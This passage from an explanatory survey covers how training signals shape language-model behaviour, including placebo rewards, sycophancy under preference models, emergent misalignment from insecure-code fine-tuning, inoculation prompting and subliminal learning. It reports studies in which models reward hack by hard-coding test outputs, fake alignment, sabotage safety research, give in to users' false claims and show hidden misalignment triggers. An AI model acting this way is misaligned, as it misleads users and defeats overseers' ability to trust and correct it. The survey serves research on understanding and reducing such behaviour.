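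Mao and colleagues also show mathematically that random updates can change average behavior even when the updates average to zero. Suppose a useful habit appears in 5% of answers, and random training is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 2. The share becomes either 28% or 0.7%, for an average of about 14%. This could explain a few large gains among many failures. It explains the rise of code in Qwen less well, because a habit that starts at 65% would fall to an average of about 57% under the same calculation.

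Gupta and Joshi describe the dispute as unresolved. The explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that different ones matter for different models. Memorization plausibly explains part of Qwen's results on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo-2's results on synthetic problems. Clipping may strengthen common habits in one experiment, while another may produce gains without clipping.

### Using a placebo reward

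Under all the explanations, a behavior can become more common during training without the content of the reward having caused it. Comparing a model before and after training can't detect this. The Qwen3-8B result on abstention comes from such a comparison. The reward probably did cause the change, because abstention was rewarded and rose so much, but a group rewarded by coin toss would have made the case stronger.

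The placebo group should differ from the main group only in what the reward depends on. A constant reward doesn't work for GRPO, because every answer then has an advantage of zero and the model doesn't change. A coin toss is better, but it may give the higher reward more or less often than the real reward does, which affects the size of the updates. One solution is to compute the real rewards for each group of answers and then shuffle them among those answers. Each group keeps the same set of advantages, but a correct answer is no more likely than a wrong one to receive the higher reward.

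The effect of the reward's content is then the difference between the main group and the placebo group. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points on MATH-500, about a quarter of the apparent effect. This subtraction assumes that correct rewards have the same side effects as coin-toss rewards, plus an effect of their own. The falling use of code under correct rewards suggests that the side effects differ, so the 7.7 points are best treated as a difference in results, not a measure of how much the model learned from being right.

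Both groups need replicate runs. A single run of the OLMo-2 experiment could have shown a placebo gain of 48 points or a loss of 20. Testing different starting models is just as important, because more Qwen seeds would only have confirmed a result that doesn't hold for OLMo-2.

Varying how much information the reward carries is also useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker gave the wrong verdict on a chosen share of questions. With 40% of verdicts wrong, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the math model, improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. It reached 75.85% when every verdict was correct. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, it learned nothing. Its improvement depended on the reward much more clearly than the math model's did. Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive to these errors and collapsed at 30%.

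Errors have a different effect when a model can cause them. In another experiment in the survey, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. With a checker that accepted answers beginning with "Certainly", accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared. Rewarding answers by coin toss can make such habits more common by accident, but here the checker rewarded them directly. Comparing the two cases is one way to tell which has happened.

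A placebo is less necessary when an experiment compares two informative rewards that should move the behavior in opposite directions. In the tool game, one reward produced planners and the other produced networks that looked one step ahead. Clipping and random drift occurred in both groups, so neither can easily explain why the groups diverged.

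## Sycophancy under different preference models

A chat model's reward usually comes from a preference model, not from a program that checks answers. The covariance formula implies that the effect of training against this reward on sycophancy should depend on which preference model does the scoring and on what users ask. The formula therefore doesn't predict in general that harder training makes a chat model more sycophantic, although this is a common claim.

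The result may also depend on what counts as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tracked three kinds in its optimization experiments. In *feedback sycophancy*, a model comments more favorably on a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it. In *answer sycophancy*, the model's answers to factual questions shift toward the user's guess. In *mimicry sycophancy*, the model repeats the user's misattribution of a famous poem, although it can name the right poet when asked.

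### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues first examined the human choices behind preference models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

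P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the sum into a probability. Each α is the effect of one feature with the others held equal, much like the selection gradients Lande and Arnold estimated for animals.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature had a large effect. The largest raised the probability that an answer was chosen from 50% to about 56% (α ≈ 0.24). The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

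Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression with some recorded features left out, to see how much an unrecorded feature might matter. Matching the user's views remained one of the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. This is reassuring, but a feature missing from the original list could still matter.

A bigger problem is that matching a user's views is often the right thing to do. A model should give a vegetarian recipe to someone who asks for one, and it should agree with someone who says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted the claims in users' messages by whether they were valid. They scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claim. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted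 the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Margin for agreement, all claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, favors agreement mostly where the user is right. Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website choose between two models' answers, strongly favors agreement with mistaken moral claims. Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries, slightly penalizes such agreement.

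Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that labels reward more sycophancy when the prompt's writer also judges the answers, since that person is likely to share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their topics, answers and instructions to raters. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by having prompt writers and strangers label the same pairs and training a preference model on each group's labels.

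### Raising the pressure

To test how a preference model affects behavior, Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They applied best-of-N sampling with the preference model used to train Claude 2, raising N from 1 to 32. In separate experiments, they measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older assistant with its own preference model.

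| Experiment | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2's preference model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Rose | No rise reported | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning of the older assistant | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy matched the common claim in every row. Mimicry fell under best-of-N but rose during reinforcement learning, even though the same preference model scored the responses in both. However, the answering model and the training prompts were different, and reinforcement learning on one prompt can also change responses to others.

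The last two rows don't isolate the effect of the preference model either. The older assistant and Claude 2 had different preference models, but they were also different models with different training. A rise in sycophancy during reinforcement learning also doesn't prove that the reward caused it, as the coin-toss experiments showed.

### Swapping the preference model

A better experiment keeps the answering model and the optimization pressure fixed and changes only the preference model. Suppose 60% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it. Whenever a pair contains one of each, preference model A scores the correction higher 60% of the time, and preference model B does so 90% of the time. With N = 2, both answers agree in 36% of pairs and the pair is mixed in 48%. The share of chosen answers that agree is then

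A: 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.55

B: 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.41

Raising the optimization pressure with preference model A lowers sycophancy from 60% to 55%. Comparing A with B shows that 14 points of the remaining sycophancy depend on the choice of preference model, a problem that someone who tested only A might miss. A still favors corrections overall, but less than B does.

Best-of-N sampling makes it easy to apply the same optimization pressure with different preference models because only the ranking of the answers matters. If there are no ties, the KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, about 2.5 for N = 32, whichever preference model is used. In reinforcement learning, using the same KL penalty coefficient β isn't enough, because the pressure also depends on how widely each preference model's scores vary.

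Sharma and colleagues changed how a preference model scored answers without building a second model. Before each conversation that Claude 2's preference model scored, they inserted a user's request for accurate answers that ignore the user's own opinions or mistakes, followed by the assistant's promise to comply. At equal N, the ordinary version consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the truth-prompted one, even for answer and mimicry sycophancy, which the ordinary version reduced as N increased. Sycophancy therefore tracks the preference model's scoring here, although raising N alone would have suggested that the scoring worked against two of the three forms of sycophancy. The inserted request may also have changed how the preference model scored tone or length, so the experiment doesn't prove that favoring agreement explains the whole difference.

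In a harder test, the researchers sorted 266 common misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. They instructed the helpful-only model to agree with the user and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's preference model ranked first was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an idealized "oracle" preference model that always ranks truthful answers above sycophantic ones, the figure was still about 25%.

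The oracle can fail only when there is no truthful answer to choose, so for about a quarter of these misconceptions, presumably none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. No preference model could have helped there. The other 50 percentage points are cases where a truthful answer was available but Claude 2's preference model ranked a sycophantic one above it. However, these truthful answers came from a model instructed to agree, so they may have been poor in other ways.

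In another comparison, the preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts using a related preference model, which gave those answers an advantage. Some of the apparent reward for agreement is therefore a reward for detailed, well-written answers.

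Human judges had similar trouble. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes. They may have found the wrong answers convincing.

### Two reward models, opposite directions

In experiments with openly available models, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that the choice of preference model can even determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. They studied feedback sycophancy by having one language model, OpenChat-3.5, comment on poems. It gave feedback on each poem three times, first without knowing the user's opinion, then after the user claimed to like the poem, and again after the user claimed to dislike it.

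GPT-4 judged how often each opinion made the feedback more positive than the neutral version. The positivity gap is the difference between the two rates. It would be zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always followed it. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman asked it twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

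Two reward models (another name for preference models), UltraRM and Starling-RM, were each used to rank up to 32 comments per prompt. As the number of comments increased, the gap grew with UltraRM but clearly shrank with Starling-RM. The UltraRM test used 300 poems and the Starling-RM test only 100, but both used the same answering model and the same range of comment counts.

Papadatos and Freedman suggest two explanations for the result with Starling-RM. It was trained only on AI-generated preferences, so it may have avoided some human bias, although the AI that generated them was itself somewhat sycophantic. Or it may have been too small to learn that agreement is rewarded, with 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion. The two reward models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them can't separate the explanations. Training reward models of both sizes on both kinds of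 data would separate them.

Starling-RM also gives different results under different kinds of optimization. Its developers used it to train OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning, producing Starling-LM. On 100 poems, Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, whereas best-of-N sampling with the same reward model had made OpenChat-3.5 less sycophantic. The difference was small and could come from the training prompts, the amount of optimization pressure or a side effect of the algorithm. Whatever the cause, best-of-N is an imperfect guide to the effects of training with a reward model.

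Papadatos and Freedman then changed the objective directly by subtracting a penalty:

new reward = R − λS

R is the original reward and S is a sycophancy score from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. The probe was trained on about 400 labeled answers, and λ was set so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward across answers. With the penalty, best-of-N reduced the gap under UltraRM instead of increasing it. Under Starling-RM, the gap fell further than it had without the penalty.

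Sycophancy therefore changes when the reward targets it, but what the probe detected is less clear. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the sycophantic answers were positive or negative to match the user's opinion, while the others were neutral. A probe that had learned only to penalize strong opinions would also shrink the gap. Having users ask for feedback on poems that deserve strong praise or criticism, without giving their own opinion, could test this.

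### Predicting the direction for each prompt

If the covariance formula is right, we should be able to predict the direction of change from the scores alone. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. A prompt's *reward tilt* is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

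The tilt favored agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the larger models still had the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N to a different language model's answers. As predicted, increasing N raised sycophancy on the prompts whose tilt favored agreement and lowered it on the others.

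This result follows partly from the formula, which would have nearly guaranteed it, at least at small N, if the same answers had been used both to measure the tilt and as best-of-N candidates. The formula does not guarantee that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers also predicts what happens to another model's ordinary answers, so that finding is new. The tilt therefore seems to depend largely on the reward model and the prompt, and a developer could measure it before training.

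The ordinary answers also partly address a weakness in the tilt measurement. The agreeing answers were written under an instruction never to admit that the user might be wrong, so they probably sounded more confident, and a reward model might score confidence highly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they didn't control for length or sentiment. But if the tilt came only from the instructed style, it would be unlikely to predict the direction of change in answers written without those instructions. The prompts are also a little noisy. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so there is no mistake to correct.

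A reward model can encourage sycophancy on many prompts and still reduce it overall, because its tilt can favor agreement on some prompts and disfavor it on others. Suppose best-of-N raises agreement by 10 points on the 35% of prompts where the tilt favors it and lowers agreement by 10 points on the rest. The average change is 3.5 − 6.5, a fall of 3 points. A developer who checked only the average would miss that sycophancy rose on more than a third of prompts.

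The common claim that preference models increase sycophancy is therefore too broad. Some do, but the direction of the effect depends on the preference model, the prompt and the kind of sycophancy. Results from complete training pipelines are also mixed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

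### Retraining with a different rubric

Swapping preference models under best-of-N shows which answers each one would select, but not what a model trained against it would learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on different rewards, which came from a language model that graded answers against a written rubric. They took 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had another language model write two rubrics for each, one that emphasized the value and one that favored its opposite. They then trained 40 copies of the same Llama 3.2 3B model, one per rubric, for 1,000 steps each on the same pool of prompts.

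The experiment used GRPO, which scales rewards within each group and so kept the training pressure roughly equal across rubrics. The evaluation counted inappropriate agreement, cases where the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The table shows how much more often this happened under the emphasizing rubrics.

| Training step | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
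| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

After 1,000 steps, the rates were 39.88% under the emphasizing rubrics, 37.89% under a neutral rubric, and 36.93% under the opposing rubrics. The gap between the emphasizing and opposing rubrics had the same sign for all 20 values, which would be very unlikely if the rubric made no difference. It also widened as training continued, as one would expect if the reward was causing it. But even at the end, changing the rubric changed only about 3 answers in 100.

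The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to make the grader favor sycophancy, and some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even of factual errors. Supportiveness, whose rubric rewarded validating the user's views, had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Whether rewarding a pleasant-sounding value makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on how the rubric defines that value.

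### Reversing the labels

The largest change in sycophancy came from reversing the labels in a preference dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used direct preference optimization (DPO). Instead of using a separate preference model, DPO trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

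The researchers studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. About half of its preference data paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model's answer was always marked as preferred, without a person or AI judging either one. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, objected to the answer in 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

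| Training | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | About 12% |
| Large model's answer preferred | 35% |
| Small model's answer preferred | 0.6% |

The last two rows used the same prompts and answers and differed only in their labels. Sycophancy tracks the labels. But a low score doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since a model that never changed its answers would score zero.

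OLMo 3's preference data don't support the explanation that the large model's answers were more sycophantic. An AI grader found that 5.93% of preferred answers agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.41% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in.

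Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Let p_L(y) and p_S(y) be the probabilities that the large and small models give answer y. If one answer in a pair came from each model, the odds that y is the large model's and y′ the small one's are

p_L(y) p_S(y′) / (p_L(y′) p_S(y))

Taking the logarithm gives log(p_L(y)/p_S(y)) minus the same expression for y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward that best fits these labels is therefore log(p_L(y)/p_S(y)), which is higher for answers that are more likely under the large model relative to the small one. When challenged, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training OLMo 3 to be more like the large model and less like the small one can therefore make it give in more often too, even though the training data contain no examples of this behavior.

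The increase in agreement looks like a correlated response. It also shows the limits of a formula that treats each prompt separately. Agreement had almost no relation to the labels on the training prompts, so the formula predicts little change there. The increase appeared on other prompts, in kinds of conversations that the data hardly contained.

Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by training 15 models on answers written by different pairs of models. The log ratio of each pair's sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.

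The researchers found the same pattern in Tülu 3, which builds on a different pretrained model. Training on its original preference data, in which an AI judge chose among answers from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy. Sycophancy more than doubled when they kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of the large and small Qwen models. The evidence covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so it may not extend to larger models or to flattery.

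The effect would be hard to remove by cleaning the data. Blank and colleagues used a method that had worked on another unwanted behavior to find the examples most closely associated with sycophancy. Removing 60,000 of these examples didn't reduce the effect, while a random 75,000 comparisons were enough to produce it in full. The effect depended on which models had written the answers, and a developer can check those models for sycophancy before training on their answers.

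## Fine-tuning on matched datasets that differ in one respect

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on comparisons that contained almost no examples of giving in to a user. To learn which feature of a dataset causes a side effect like this, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on datasets that differ in only one feature, then measure a behavior outside the training task.

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is

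L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the target answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. A researcher can change only the answers or only the prompts. Either change alters the objective, but if only the prompts change, the model still learns to write the same answers.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other chat models on about 6,000 examples in which users asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant gave them insecure code without a warning. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

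*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original study and repeats the comparison. One control changes the answers and the other changes the requests.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure code | 20% on 8 questions, 6% on 48 others |
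| Secure | The same | Secure code | Close to zero |
| Class request | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class | The same insecure code | Close to zero |

The first row has two rates because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards, because they had produced interesting answers, but fixed the other 48 in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect that this selection inflated the higher rate.

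The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The class-request dataset has the same answers as the insecure dataset, so the broad misalignment can't come just from learning to write insecure code, or from damage that flawed code does to a model whatever the context. It must depend on how the answers relate to the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant seems malicious when it slips flawed code to an unsuspecting user, but is only being helpful when it supplies that code for a class.

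But the model might have learned to be misaligned only when a prompt resembles a class request. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by wrapping ordinary questions in text about preparing class materials. With this wrapper, GPT-4.1 models trained on class requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven seeds, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o trained on class requests, the rate was 0.3%. So the class request prevents most of the misalignment in GPT-4o but partly hides it in GPT-4.1.

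Mixing in other data can also hide the misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When they also told it to format its answers as Python strings, 25.0% were misaligned. A researcher who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that the ordinary chat had removed the effect of the insecure code.

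### How widely the effect replicates

Fine-tuning on almost anything can make a model somewhat less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore define emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code. They trained each copy on 5,400 examples, then had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code wrote about finding the person and using a gun.

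The effect replicated in GPT-4o. On a test of deception, the insecure model did 23.1 percentage points worse than the secure one. Among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds tried. Both have over 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect grew with size (r = 0.67).

Other training data can have stronger effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers on 26.8% of attempts after medical fine-tuning, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. However, such rates are hard to compare between studies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and may reflect lost ability rather than bad intent. Their benchmark tracks eight kinds of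 misbehavior separately. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested models at intervals during training. On average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill at the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically significant. In one DeepSeek run, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Broad misalignment looks like a byproduct, since the models didn't need it to learn most of the task. But it may have begun earlier, when the effect was still too small to reach significance.

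The last few percent of improvement in fit may also matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, hoping to find a model that fitted the data equally well but was better aligned. They found no strong example. The two results are compatible if most of the skill comes early and the misalignment comes with the later reduction in loss.

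### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The class requests differ from the original prompts in many ways, including length and tone. Inoculation prompting changes the framing more cleanly. It gives every training prompt an added instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, keeps the answers the same, and removes the instruction for testing.

In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the added line "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that line, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than a model trained on the same code without the line. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

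The inoculated model might have tied everything it learned to the extra line. To check, Tan and colleagues compared a line about a habit of putting subtle errors in code with a placebo that had nearly the same wording but didn't mention errors. Only the first line prevented most of the misalignment. Both lines were absent at test time, so the change of prompt between training and testing can't alone explain the difference.

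The same instruction also worked for a dataset with no harmful content, in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes caused none. Tan and colleagues think the model treats the unpopular tastes as a sign of ill will. The result is hard to explain as a model learning one bad act and generalizing to others.

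One proposed explanation is that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives the next word of a target answer probability p. The loss for that word is −log p, and its slope with respect to the word's score, the number the network converts into a probability, is −(1 − p). If p is 0.05, training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.95. If the inoculating instruction has already raised p to 0.8, the strength is only 0.2. Training then changes the model less, so there is less to carry over to other prompts.

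To test whether the meaning of the instruction matters, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts during this second stage suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as directly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" suppressed capitals less reliably. The model had learned to connect Bob with Spanish only in the first stage, so at least in Bob's case the effect depended on the meaning the model had learned for the prompt.

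*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) applied the method to a proxy problem much like the coin game. In the training data, a user proposes an always-correct solution to an arithmetic problem, and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. Because the user is always right, agreeing with the user and agreeing with the truth earn the same reward. Models trained on this data became sycophantic and accepted wrong solutions too. Most training prompts that told the model to assume the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, while unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did little.

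Across several tasks, instructions that made the starting model show more of the bad behavior usually suppressed it better when used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, which fits the explanation about surprise. But the method is sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

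Inoculated models can also have hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated with the line about an evil assistant, gave misaligned answers when instructed in the system prompt to be truth-seeking or direct. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, the researchers used an inoculating prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they used the prompt again in testing, 21.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Inoculation therefore changes where the behavior appears as well as how often.

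### When reinforcement learning rewards cheating

These experiments used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can also earn reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. A coding model might hard-code the expected outputs or end the program before the tests run.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained on the company's real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat in these environments also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Using a prompt during training that described the cheating as acceptable largely prevented these other behaviors, although the models still cheated.

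*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and is the source of the effect sizes here. The model trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the uninoculated models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Misalignment was measured with a combined score from ten separate evaluations, including one in which the model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while inoculated runs scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

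In this experiment, cheating earned the same reward with and without the inoculating prompt. Misalignment therefore depended both on which act was rewarded and on what that act implied about the assistant's character or intentions, given everything the model had already learned.

In another part of the study, however, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculating prompt. The documents seemed to work, because the model defended reward hacking even in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that hadn't seen the documents, with misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs. A model's stated opinion of an act is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from being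 rewarded for it.

However, the documents could create a new association. When other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that training of this size can add an association more easily than override one from pretraining, though they tested only one model and one environment.

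A replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had less consistent results. It used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of several sizes. When a prompt described the available hacks, all the models learned to cheat under most settings, but they didn't become consistently misaligned. The most misaligned of these averaged a misalignment rate of 6.4% across several tests. Inoculation didn't clearly help, and inoculated models had the highest rates on two tests.

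This is weak evidence against inoculation, because Golechha and colleagues trained only one model for each prompt and used a setting that they later suspected of reducing misalignment. If cheating produces little misalignment without an inoculation prompt, the prompt has little to prevent. But their results count against a general claim that models become broadly misaligned when they learn to cheat.

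### More cheating from honest answers

Inoculation adds an explanation for bad behavior to the training prompt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did roughly the reverse. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong, along with a prompt that urged it to pass the tests even by cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without the cheating prompt.

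The two datasets had the same honest solutions, all correctly labeled, and differed only in the prompt. After training on the solutions without the original prompt, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. A copy trained with the original prompt left in cheated less.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The labels covered only the final code, but fine-tuning also reinforced every word of the reasoning. Thinking about how to pass the tests follows the instructions in the original prompt. Training without that prompt teaches the model to think this way unprompted, which sometimes leads to cheating.

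Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions to see whether GPT-4o-mini was picking up something only it could recognize in its own writing. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot from the start. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in, so some of the effect must come from content that other models can use too. Training on the code without the reasoning would test this explanation more directly.

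The training objective included the reasoning as well as the code, so it partly rewarded thoughts about cheating. A researcher who looked only at the labels would get the objective wrong, and could wrongly conclude from this result that training produced the opposite of what it rewarded.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Reading all of the training data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A "teacher" model, told that it loves cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining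 lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often says cats.

A mathematical argument shows why this can happen. Suppose the student starts with weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where d is small. Let f be the network's outputs on some set of inputs, and let J be the matrix of their slopes with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step of gradient descent is approximately

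Δθ = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and d is

dᵀΔθ = η‖Jd‖²

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any inputs never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. This doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait, such as a love of cats, but it shows how a trait can emerge as a side effect of training on outputs unrelated to it.

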